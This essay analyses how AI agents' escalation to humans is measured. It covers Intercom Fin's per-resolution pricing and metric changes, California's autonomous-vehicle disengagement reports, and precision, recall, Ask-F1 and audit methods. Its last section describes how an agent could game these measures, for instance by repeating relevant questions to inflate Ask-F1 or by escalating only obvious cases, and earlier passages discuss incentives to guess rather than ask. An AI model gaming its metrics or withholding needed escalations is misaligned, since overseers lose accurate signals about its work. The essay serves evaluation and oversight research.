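Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers other businesses' customers. According to Fin's pricing page, a business pays $0.99 for each "outcome", and a $49 monthly plan includes the first 50. The main kind of outcome is a resolution. Intercom records one if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, and assumes one if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours.

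| How the conversation ends | Does Intercom charge $0.99? |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | Yes |
| Fin answers and the customer is silent for 24 hours | Yes |
| A frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer asks for a human, or Fin detects frustration and escalates | No |
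| Fin escalates under a rule that the business set for all conversations | No |
| Fin hands over at a step that the business wrote into a procedure | Yes, since March 12, 2026 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |

A resolution differs slightly from containment, because Intercom still charges when an employee joins a conversation after Fin has answered, unless the customer has asked for more help. According to Intercom's notice of the March change, a phone call counts as resolved if the caller asks a question, gets at least one answer from Fin, and the call ends. That would seem to include calls in which the caller hangs up in annoyance.

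Simple arithmetic shows when these rules favor guessing over asking. Suppose a customer wants to cancel, and the business has two plans with different cancellation terms. Fin can guess the plan, with probability p of being right, or ask which plan the customer has. A share r of customers will reply to the question and then get the right answer. Customers who get a right answer ask for nothing more. Of those who get a wrong answer, a share g leave and never return to the conversation. Guessing earns Intercom more when

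p + (1 − p)g > r, which rearranges to g > (r − p)/(1 − p).

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.9, asking solves the problem for 90% of customers and guessing for 70%. Yet guessing earns Intercom more if g, the share of customers who leave quietly after getting a wrong answer, is over two-thirds. If all of them leave quietly, Intercom earns $0.99 per conversation from guessing and about $0.89 from asking. This share corresponds to 1 − d in the earlier analysis, the chance that nobody reports a mistake.

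The difference is starker for an ordinary escalation, because Intercom earns nothing from it. Any answer, however doubtful, earns more on average as long as some customers accept it or leave the conversation.

Other parts of the arrangement counter this incentive. Intercom loses the charge when a customer returns to the conversation, and a business that hears enough complaints can cancel its contract. Businesses can also write their own escalation rules, and Fin hands over by default when a customer asks for a human or seems frustrated. That handoff may come late, though. In the Alibaba field experiment described earlier, human workers had more trouble rescuing a conversation once the customer was frustrated.

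Until March 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions, so it earned nothing when Fin handed a case to a person. Now it also earns $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business has written to end in a handoff, such as collecting the details of a disputed payment and passing the case to the billing team. Intercom still earns nothing when Fin turns out to be unable to help partway through an unplanned conversation, which is where the agent's judgment about escalation matters most.

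The price also depends on how the business writes the instruction. Suppose that 100 customers dispute a payment and Fin could resolve 20 cases alone. If Fin attempts them all and the other 80 customers ask for more help, Intercom earns $19.80. If a general escalation rule sends all 100 to employees, Intercom earns nothing. If the same transfers are steps in a procedure, it earns $99. In this example, Intercom earns the most from the procedure, while the business has a reason to use the general rule because those transfers are free. Procedures may still be worth paying for if Fin's preparation saves employees time.

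None of this shows that Fin guesses more or escalates less than an agent sold on other terms. Intercom's pricing gives it a financial interest in conversations ending in certain ways, but the pricing rules don't show how it trained or configured Fin in response. A researcher with access to Intercom's records could compare similar businesses before and after March 12 to check whether Fin began handing over the kinds of cases it had previously tried to answer.

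CallMiner recommends charging for use instead, so that the vendor is no longer rewarded for keeping customers away from employees. The business would then want the agent to recognize quickly when it can't help, because the business would pay for every wasted minute. But the vendor would earn money from those minutes, which would give it a reason to keep customers talking.

### A higher resolution rate from the same conversations

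Intercom also reports Fin's performance to the businesses that use it. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, explains how the company changed these figures in June 2026. Intercom calculates an automation rate, the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, as the product of two other rates:

automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate.

The involvement rate is the share of conversations in which Fin took part, and the resolution rate is the share of those that it resolved. Previously, Fin counted as taking part whenever it was active. Under the new definition, it counts only if it had an opportunity to answer.

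Sher's example is a business with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, but escalation rules let it answer in only 500, and it resolved 250. The table shows the effect of the new definition. Its last column extends the example by supposing that the business adds a rule sending another 100 difficult conversations to employees, 20 of which Fin would have resolved.

| Measure | Old definition | New definition | New definition, with the extra rule |
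|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| Resolution rate | 33% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Automation rate | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The resolution rate rises from 33% to 50% although Fin has done nothing differently. A good argument for the new definition is that under the old one, the extra rule would have lowered the rate to about 31%, making Fin look worse because the business had chosen to send difficult cases to people. The rule now raises the rate, so a manager who watches it no longer has a reason to delete the rule.

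However, a business can easily raise the new resolution rate by letting Fin answer only simple questions. The rate also leaves out customers who ask for an employee before asking anything else, so a business whose customers refuse to talk to the agent could still report a high rate. Both problems show up in the automation rate, because its denominator includes every conversation. But the automation rate also falls whenever the business sends cases Fin could solve to employees, and Sher describes it as the measure of the business value Fin delivers.

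Intercom's dashboards now classify the 250 conversations that Fin couldn't answer as "Fin Constrained" and list the reasons, including which escalation rules were responsible. Sher suggests that businesses "act on them" to improve the automation rate. This could help a business find an outdated rule that sends easy questions to employees. It could also lead a manager to loosen a rule that sends suspected fraud to a specialist, because the dashboard presents the rule as a limit on Fin and has no figure for the harm the rule prevents.

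The change does not affect billing. Intercom recalculated rates back to October 1, 2025 using the new definitions, but existing custom reports keep the old ones, so two reports at the same business can show resolution rates of 33% and 50% for the same month.

### Customers who come back

When a customer returns, it can show that a problem assumed to be resolved wasn't. Intercom's refund rule covers customers who return to the same conversation, but not those who start a new one about the same problem. Because Intercom charges by the conversation, it could charge again if the customer doesn't reply to the second answer. A customer who phones the business instead may not appear in Fin's records.

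Some of Intercom's customers have noticed the gap. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) of the software company Deliverect asked Intercom in May 2026 to report how many people open a new conversation within a chosen time after Fin resolves one. Osmundsen wrote that silence is not a safe sign that a problem was solved, and that even customers who confirm an answer may later find it was wrong. Intercom marked the request as released in June.

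*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a forum post from August, raises the harder case of customers who return through another channel. An experienced user replied that he hoped such cases were rare but had not measured them. Neither discussion contains figures, so they give reason for concern but don't show how many of Fin's resolutions are false.

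Repeat contacts would be an imperfect measure even with good data. CallMiner suggests counting customers who return with the same issue within 24 or 48 hours, but if Fin promises a customer a refund in five days, that customer has no reason to return so soon. A longer period would catch more of these cases but would also count more customers who have a new problem. No period would catch customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. To estimate those errors, a business would have to check a random sample of conversations in which the customer went silent, for example by asking the customers what happened and comparing Fin's answers with the correct ones.

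### California's disengagement reports

Car developers faced a similar problem when other people turned a regulator's data into a ranking. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report each year their disengagements, or switches from automated driving to the human test driver. The legal definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take control. It also covered driverless cars whose automated mode had to be turned off for safety.

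For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, who or what initiated the switch, and the cause in plain language. It also had to report every car's monthly test mileage. Anyone could therefore divide miles by disengagements and compare companies.

Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple 118. Tesla reported no disengagements, but it had driven only 12 miles, on a single trip around its headquarters. A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. The DMV repeated this warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), when it announced the last annual reports before changing the rules.

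The companies publicized their disengagement rates but also criticized the measure. Waymo (2019) publicized a 50% fall in its rate, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a car was doing its job. A year later, it said the measure gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Yet The Robot Report quoted Cruise announcing an average of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies didn't adequately explain the circumstances of their disengagements.

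The reports had advantages. They were the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public at the time. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that serious crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. Disengagements are far more common, so they could signal trouble long before a company had driven that far.

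### How the rate could improve without a better car

A company can reduce its disengagements by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 1,000 miles in a busy city and one every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If the company divides 100,000 test miles equally between them, it can expect a disengagement about every 1,900 miles. If it drives only 10,000 of those miles in the city, it can expect one about every 6,900 miles, more than three times as far, even though the car is the same.

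In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt alleged that companies pick demonstration routes carefully, avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limit the maneuvers their cars attempt, all to keep disengagements down. His company, Cruise, had an interest in the argument because it did all its Californian testing in San Francisco. In the quoted passage, he discusses demonstration rides and names no companies, so it doesn't show how much route selection affected the annual reports.

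Test drivers have even more direct control over the number of disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a study of reports up to November 2018, in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements because they felt uncomfortable with a maneuver or didn't trust the car enough. If drivers chose not to take over in a quarter of those cases, a company would report 20% fewer disengagements. Some of those takeovers would have been unnecessary, but the drivers can't be sure which ones.

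Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving team before becoming chief executive of Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagement rates creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to intervene. A driver who hesitates to intervene in a doubtful lane change puts other people at immediate risk. But Urmson gave no example of a driver who waited too long because of this incentive.

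Drivers may also take over less often without being pressured to. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that this can happen as they come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same. The developer can also adjust when the software itself gives up control. Lowering the threshold for continuing would reduce automatic disengagements, just as an office agent hands over fewer decisions when its threshold for acting alone is lowered.

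*Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of disengagement. In a "policy" disengagement, the driver takes over before a maneuver the car hasn't learned, such as a left turn across traffic. In a "reactionary" disengagement, the driver responds to something the car is doing or seems about to do. Aurora's drivers stopped taking over before left turns when the company judged that its software could make the turns safely. The disengagement rate would have fallen just as far if Aurora had made that judgment too early, at least until drivers began reacting to bad turns.

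Companies also differed in what they reported. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform, complete reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared crash reports with disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that some disengagements mentioned in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports. The published rates were therefore incomplete, even for some events that ended in a crash. This doesn't prove that companies hid disengagements, because a missing entry might reflect a different reading of the rule or a clerical mistake.

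### What California counts now

The California DMV initially planned to keep the disengagement reports. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (April 2025), it proposed that companies applying to test without a driver also explain what caused the past year's disengagements and what they had done about them. Companies objected, and by December the department had agreed to replace disengagements with a narrower category of system failures, as described in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

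The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements are often discretionary or routine and don't necessarily indicate a failure of the automated system. The department wanted data about performance "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It credits much of this reasoning to comments from the industry it regulates. This explanation is not a finding that companies manipulated disengagements.

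The department also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. But the legal text covered only deactivations involving a failure or a safety reason, so companies may have reported some routine ones out of caution, not because the rule required it. A clearer definition might have solved part of the problem without ending the reports.

The California DMV adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to begin the new reports on failures, immobilizations, braking and mileage. The table summarizes the main requirements.

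| What companies report | When it counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it |
| Hard braking in tests | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher |
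| Crashes | The crash meets the federal reporting rules |
| Mileage | Every month |

Many of these duties now extend beyond testing. Companies with a permit for commercial service previously didn't have to report disengagements in that service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, so the old reports left out a large share of the driving that affected the public.

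A test driver's precautionary takeover no longer counts toward a reported total unless the driver was responding to a system failure. This removes the most worrying incentive, which was to hesitate before taking over. But the company now has to judge whether a bad driving decision is a malfunction. For example, the car might start to change lanes into a gap that is too small, and the driver might stop it, even though every component works. The definition includes degraded performance, so the company could decide either way. If it decides that this wasn't a malfunction, the DMV may never learn of the takeover.

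If a remote assistant advises a stuck driverless car and the car then continues by itself, this doesn't count as an immobilization, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. A developer therefore has no reason to discourage its cars from asking for advice just to improve this figure. But a car that often needs advice will look the same in the immobilization reports as one that rarely does.

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times about getting cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not meet the new definition of an immobilization, even though they blocked traffic. For stops that do meet it, the company must report how long the car was stationary and whether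 it obstructed emergency vehicles, among other details. These details measure harm to the public much better than a count of takeovers could.

The DMV had the same problem with hard braking. A car may brake suddenly because it wrongly reacts to a shadow or because it correctly detects a child. The department narrowed its reporting requirement because reports of harmless or appropriate braking could mislead the public. It also dropped a proposal that permit applications explain what led to each event. Companies must still report what type of object triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it, which should help analysts distinguish some good stops from bad ones.

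Police officers can now also issue notices when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. These notices don't depend on the company's view of its own car, but they go to the company, which must forward them to the DMV, usually within 72 hours. According to the Assembly's paper, the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no specific penalty for a notice.

### Comparing support contracts with car tests

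Lin and colleagues identify four reasons why data from a working AI system may not support comparisons: the recorded event may not reflect the ability being measured, systems may have had different opportunities to fail, they may work in different conditions, and people may record the events differently. They developed the list from driverless cars and propose that evaluators settle these points before comparing systems. All four also apply to customer support. A customer who stops replying may still have the problem. A business that gives Fin only password questions will get better figures than one that gives it billing disputes, and the vendor decides what counts as a resolution.

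Intercom has a direct financial incentive to keep counts low, because it earns $0.99 when a customer goes quiet after an answer. California never charged companies for disengagements. The pressure there came from comparing the counts, which the DMV warned against. A regulator that publishes a figure for one purpose may have little control over how investors, reporters and the companies themselves use it.

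The two cases also differ in who can intervene. A test driver is trained to watch for errors and can often see one developing, but works for the company that will report the takeover. Customers are independent of Intercom, but they often can't tell that an answer is wrong because they asked without already knowing it. In the earlier notation, d is probably higher in a test car, and the company can lower it through the instructions it gives its drivers.

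Missed interventions leave better evidence in driverless-car testing than in customer support. If a test driver fails to act, the car may crash, and the company has to report the crash separately. A customer who follows a support agent's wrong advice generates no comparable report. Near misses on the road can still go unrecorded, but researchers can compare crashes with mileage, as Kusano and colleagues did for 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Lin and colleagues consider such studies stronger than raw counts, though they caution that Waymo's involvement makes transparent methods and independent replication important.

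Both revisions reduced the penalty for involving a person. Intercom removed conversations that Fin couldn't answer from the denominator of its resolution rate, and California removed precautionary takeovers from its reports. California also required reports of events that affect the public directly, such as a car blocking a fire engine. Intercom's closest equivalent is the recontact measure that Osmundsen requested, but Intercom still counts a conversation as a success for billing when the customer doesn't reply after an answer.

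## Metrics that pair intervention rate with appropriate escalation

Intercom and California both changed which events they count, but neither set of figures directly measures how often a person should have stepped in and didn't. To measure that, we have to sort every task by whether the agent escalated it and whether it needed a person.

| | The task needed a person | The task needed nobody |
|---|---|---|
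| **The agent escalated** | Needed escalation | Needless escalation |
| **The agent did not escalate** | Missed case | Correct silence |

An intervention rate counts the cases an agent escalates, whether or not they needed escalation. It leaves out the cases the agent doesn't escalate, except when somebody notices a missed case and steps in. An agent can therefore lower its rate by making fewer needless escalations, which is an improvement, or by failing to escalate cases that need it.

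### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Two standard measures separate these possibilities:

escalation precision = needed escalations / all escalations

escalation recall = needed escalations / all tasks that needed a person

Precision falls when the agent bothers people for nothing, and recall falls when it keeps cases it should hand over. Either is easy to maximize alone. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall, and an agent that escalates one obvious case and nothing else has perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine them into their harmonic mean:

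F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an agent needs both to be high.

HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 score applies the same formula to questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five blockers and asks 50 questions, with 80% recall and 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two values would be 44%, even though 46 of the 50 questions targeted no blocker.

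### Two agents and 1,000 tasks

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 need a person. Agent A escalates 100 tasks, 90 of them correctly. Agent B escalates 40, 36 correctly. Each review costs 1 and each missed case costs 10. The table also includes an agent that always escalates and one that never does. The intervention rate in the table counts only escalations.

| Agent | Intervention rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
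|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 200 |
| B | 4% | 90% | 36% | 51% | 680 |
| Always escalates | 100% | 10% | 100% | 18% | 1,000 |
| Never escalates | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |

Agent B misses 64 of the 100 cases that needed a person, and its total cost is more than three times the other agent's. A manager who saw only the intervention rate and precision would still choose B, because it interrupts people 60% less often and its interruptions are just as likely to be justified.

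The last column is the expected cost from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, added up over a workload instead of applied to a single decision. If a missed case is as bad as w reviews, agent A's total is 100 + 10w and agent B's is 40 + 64w, so B has the lower total only if w is below about 1.1.

The two extreme agents are useful baselines because they use no judgment, so an agent that decides which tasks to escalate should cost less than both. They cost the same here only because a missed case is ten times as expensive as a review and one task in ten needs a person. If a missed case cost 50, reviewing everything would still cost 1,000, while agent B would cost 3,240, so the company would do better to have people check every task than to rely on B to decide which ones to escalate.

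Expected cost for a workload has the same limits as expected cost for a single decision. Somebody has to choose one cost ratio for every kind of mistake, and the calculation assumes that reviewers are always right.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Suppose agent C escalates 200 of the same 1,000 tasks, 80 of them correctly, and agent D escalates 50, 40 of them correctly. C has 40% precision and 80% recall, D has 80% precision and 40% recall, and both have an F1 of 53%. At the costs above, C's total cost is 400 and D's is 650, but if a missed case cost only 2, C's total would be 240 and D's 170. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) also criticizes this equal weighting and proposes a score that includes the ratio of the two costs. In HiL-Bench's own results, GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 on the software tasks, although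 Claude solved about seven times as many of them.

F1 also ignores correct silence, because true negatives don't appear in its formula. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that their number can change arbitrarily without affecting the score. Agent A made 10 needless escalations among 900 tasks that needed nobody, a rate of 1.1%. If it had made the same 10 among only 20 such tasks, it would have interrupted someone on half of them, and its F1 would still be 90%.

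F1 also depends on the workload because precision falls when few cases need a person, as with the patient messages discussed earlier. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks needed a person, agent A would escalate 9 of them and about 11 of the other 990 at its usual error rates, and its F1 would fall to 60%.

HiL-Bench cannot test whether an agent recognizes a complete request and proceeds without asking questions, because every task contains three to five blockers. An agent that always assumes something is missing will be right on every task, although Ask-F1 penalizes any irrelevant questions it asks.

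Other tests include both tasks the agent should complete and tasks where it should stop. AgentAbstain (Liu et al.) pairs the two and gives credit only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always stops. An agent that stops at random with probability s gets a pair right with probability s(1 − s), which is at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, the best of the 17 models tested, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. But half of the test's tasks require the agent to stop, and that share may be far smaller in ordinary work, so the score doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt someone there.

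*CLEAT* (2026) also checks whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, and separately measures how much of the missing information it obtains. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, distinguishes missing details that are in the user's history from those only the user knows, so it can identify questions the agent could have answered itself. For example, if a user has made ten bookings from the same airport, the agent doesn't need to ask which airport they prefer, even if the request doesn't name one.

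*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. Ten models and three human annotators judged the same 156 proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file. GPT-5.6 Sol would have acted in 54.8% of the cases where most annotators would have stopped, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It would have stopped in 19.4% of the cases where most annotators would have acted, compared with 29.0% for the Gemini model. A company can weight two such rates by how serious each error is for it, which it can't do with a single F1 score.

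### Risk-coverage curves

Precision and recall describe an agent at one escalation threshold. A developer who can change the threshold also needs to know how the agent would perform at each setting. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, plot this as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides alone, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of declining to Chow's work in 1970, and the trade-off between risk and coverage to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

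To draw the curve, researchers let the agent finish every case, rank the cases by its confidence, and calculate what would happen if people took over the least confident ones, a few at a time. If the agent's confidence is informative, its errors are concentrated among the cases that people take first, and risk falls as coverage falls. If its confidence is meaningless, the curve is flat. The area under the curve,

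AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc,

averages the risk r over every level of coverage c, and lower is better.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for 16 agent systems that each answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. On the half of the cases used to set thresholds, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. When each kept only the half of those cases it was most confident about, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 79.2% and Sonnet 5's to 83.7%. Sonnet 5's accuracy rose more because its confidence better distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes.

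This difference affects how much human help each system needs. If the agent decides a share c of cases alone with accuracy a, and reviewers resolve the rest correctly with probability h, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h.

Chatrath and colleagues set a reliability target of 76% and tested each system on a held-out half of the cases. To meet the target, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of cases, and GPT-5.4 needed them to review 39.2%. Both systems had to meet the same target, so Sonnet 5's lower intervention rate reflects a real advantage.

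The result depends on reviewer accuracy, which the researchers assumed to be 90% but did not measure. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who were right about 81% of the time.

Review rates at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's stated confidence came in coarse steps, so the nearest usable threshold exceeded the target by a wide margin. The full curve avoids this problem, but the area under it (AURC) depends heavily on accuracy, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 16 systems. A developer could therefore improve AURC with a more accurate agent that is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. The curve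 also counts every error equally, however harmful.

### User effort and the value of the result

All of these measures treat a person's involvement as something to minimize, but in open-ended work, people often find out what they want by seeing drafts and responding to them. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen et al., 2025) proposes a framework for such work called collaborative effort scaling, which plots the user's effort against the value of what the user and agent have produced so far. The curve keeps rising as the user contributes more if the agent is a useful collaborator, and is flat if the agent wastes the user's time.

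Three numbers summarize the curve. Overall utility is the highest value reached during the collaboration, averaged over tasks. Refinement gain is the improvement from the first draft to that highest value. Usability drop is the value lost if the user gives up after a set number of rounds without progress instead of continuing to the end.

The researchers tested the framework on travel planning, with a language model playing the user. They measured effort in rounds of conversation and value by how well the plan met common-sense requirements and the user's constraints. They tested each agent in a basic version and in one with an extra step to consider whether to involve the user. The table shows some of the results, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

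| Agent | Value when working alone | First draft with the user | Final plan with the user | Loss if the user gives up early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra step | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, basic | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extra step | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 34.9% |

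The basic version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced worse plans with the user's help than without it, while the version with the extra step produced better plans with help. The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 ended with almost equally good plans, but an impatient user would have lost much more with the extra step. An intervention count could not distinguish these cases because it records only that the user took part.

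These models are now old, and the experiment covered one kind of task with simulated users. Rounds are also a crude measure of effort, because approving a hotel takes less thought than checking a week's itinerary. Overall utility counts the agent's best draft even if a later one is worse, but a real user might not know which draft to keep. The framework also doesn't cover who should make a decision. A $45,000 order that needs a manager's approval still needs it even if the manager's involvement doesn't improve the order.

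### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

Unlike the designer of a test, a company using an agent does not know which tasks need a person. The company can estimate precision fairly easily because a person looks at every escalated case and can record whether the escalation was necessary. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on cases that the agent kept and nobody examined. *PinSieve* (2026) describes this problem in a working system that screens business content for quality. Reviewers usually label the items the system escalates, but they see an item it passes only if an audit selects it.

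The most direct solution is to audit a random sample of the unescalated cases. Agent B left 960 of its 1,000 tasks unescalated, and 64 of those needed a person. Suppose the company checks one in ten of the 960, or 96 cases, and finds 6 that were missed. It would then estimate 60 missed cases in total and a recall of 36/(36 + 60), or 37.5%, close to the true 36%.

But the sample is small. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to about 126 missed cases, which puts recall between 22% and 62%. Better agents need larger audits because their misses are rarer. Agent A missed only 10 of the 900 tasks it kept, so an audit of 90 would find no misses about 35% of the time and suggest perfect recall. Even then, there could be up to about 30 missed cases, which would mean a recall of only 75%.

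A company can use its reviewers' time better by auditing risky cases more often. If an auditor checks each case i with a known probability qᵢ, each missed case found counts as 1/qᵢ cases:

estimated missed cases = sum of 1/qᵢ over the missed cases found.

For example, a company might check half of its large payments and one in 20 of its small ones. A missed case among the large payments then counts as 2, and one among the small payments counts as 20. *PinSieve* uses this weighting to estimate the share of bad items that its system passes. It also caps extreme weights, which keeps a single missed case from dominating the estimate but tends to make the estimate too low. The method fails if some kinds of cases have no chance of being checked, because weighting can't make up for their absence.

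Audits also compete with other work. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) simulated an auditing agent with limited capacity. As the load rose, the auditor reviewed a much smaller share of decisions, but its judgment on those it reviewed hardly changed. A company that tracked only the quality of completed audits would miss this drop, so it should also report how many planned audits took place. In the same simulation, an agent checking its own work flagged well under 1% of decisions, whereas a separate auditor flagged 7–62%, depending on the policy it was checking. The check therefore has to come from someone other than the agent that made the decision.

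Later corrections, such as a reversed payment, a reopened ticket or a repeat contact, can reveal missed cases more cheaply than an audit. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* used repeat contacts and customer ratings to judge the outcomes of different kinds of handover. But corrections leave out missed cases that nobody noticed, so a company that relies on them alone will overestimate recall. It can use an audit to find out what share of missed cases later get corrected, then use corrections to watch for changes between audits.

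*Monitor AI Agent Quality*, from the vendor Fin, suggests evaluating a random sample of conversations to track overall trends. One of its review criteria is whether the agent handed over when it should have and avoided unnecessary escalations. A random sample is a sound start, but it will contain few missed escalations if few conversations need a person.

### When reviewers disagree

An audit depends on reviewers being able to tell whether a task needed a person. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer science students, were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, even though they were short and stated the proposed action. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.543 on whether the agent should act or stop. It fell to 0.437 when they also had to choose between asking for permission, requesting information and refusing.

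Some of this disagreement is about what users want from an agent. In 12 scenarios, the agent proposed something the user had not asked for, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked about conflicts. Most annotators would have let the agent act in 8 of the 12, but the models almost always stopped. Many of those stops were needless escalations by the annotators' labels, although a user might prefer to be asked before a meeting is moved.

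Written rules seem to help reviewers agree. In *DiscernBench* (2026), annotators relied on the institutional constraints stated in each scenario, and Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 between pairs of them. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), three annotators agreed 85.3% of the time on whether agents had properly escalated a conflict in their information, with a kappa of 0.63. That study selected difficult cases, and the three studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a company should be able to reduce disagreement by telling its reviewers exactly which decisions belong to a manager.

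Small labeling errors can have a large effect on measured recall because so many tasks don't need a person. Suppose reviewers wrongly decide that 2% of agent A's 890 correct silences needed a person. That adds about 18 false missed cases and lowers A's measured recall from 90% to about 76%.

The problem remains when the reviewer is a language model. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes telecom conversations in which the agent correctly traced a fault to a locked SIM card and transferred the customer to a person because it couldn't unlock the card itself. Under identical instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judges sometimes marked such conversations as successes and sometimes as failures. This inconsistency affects difficult tasks most because they are more likely to need a handover.

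A company can measure how much reviewers disagree by having two people independently label the same audited cases and calculating recall from each person's labels. When Pochampally changed which annotator served as the reference, Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score moved by up to 25.3 percentage points, but the ranking of the ten models stayed much the same. Comparisons between agents may therefore be more trustworthy than any single agent's score.

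### How agents and developers could game each measure

A developer who replaces the intervention count with one of these measures creates a new target. The examples below show what a measure would reward and aren't evidence that any developer has exploited it.

An agent can achieve high precision by escalating only the most obvious cases. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 cases and got 21 wrong. A rule added afterwards sent two cases to a person. If both were among the agent's mistakes, precision would be perfect, but recall would still be below 10% because 19 wrong decisions would have gone through.

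Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but an agent can raise its score by repeating relevant ones. The formula counts every question that targets a blocker, even one the agent has already resolved. Suppose an agent asks ten questions, four of which resolve four of five blockers, for an Ask-F1 of 53%. If it then rephrases one of those four questions ten times, its precision rises from 40% to 70% and its Ask-F1 to 75%, without the agent learning anything new. Elfeki and colleagues subtract points for questions about resolved blockers in their training reward, but not in the published definition of Ask-F1.

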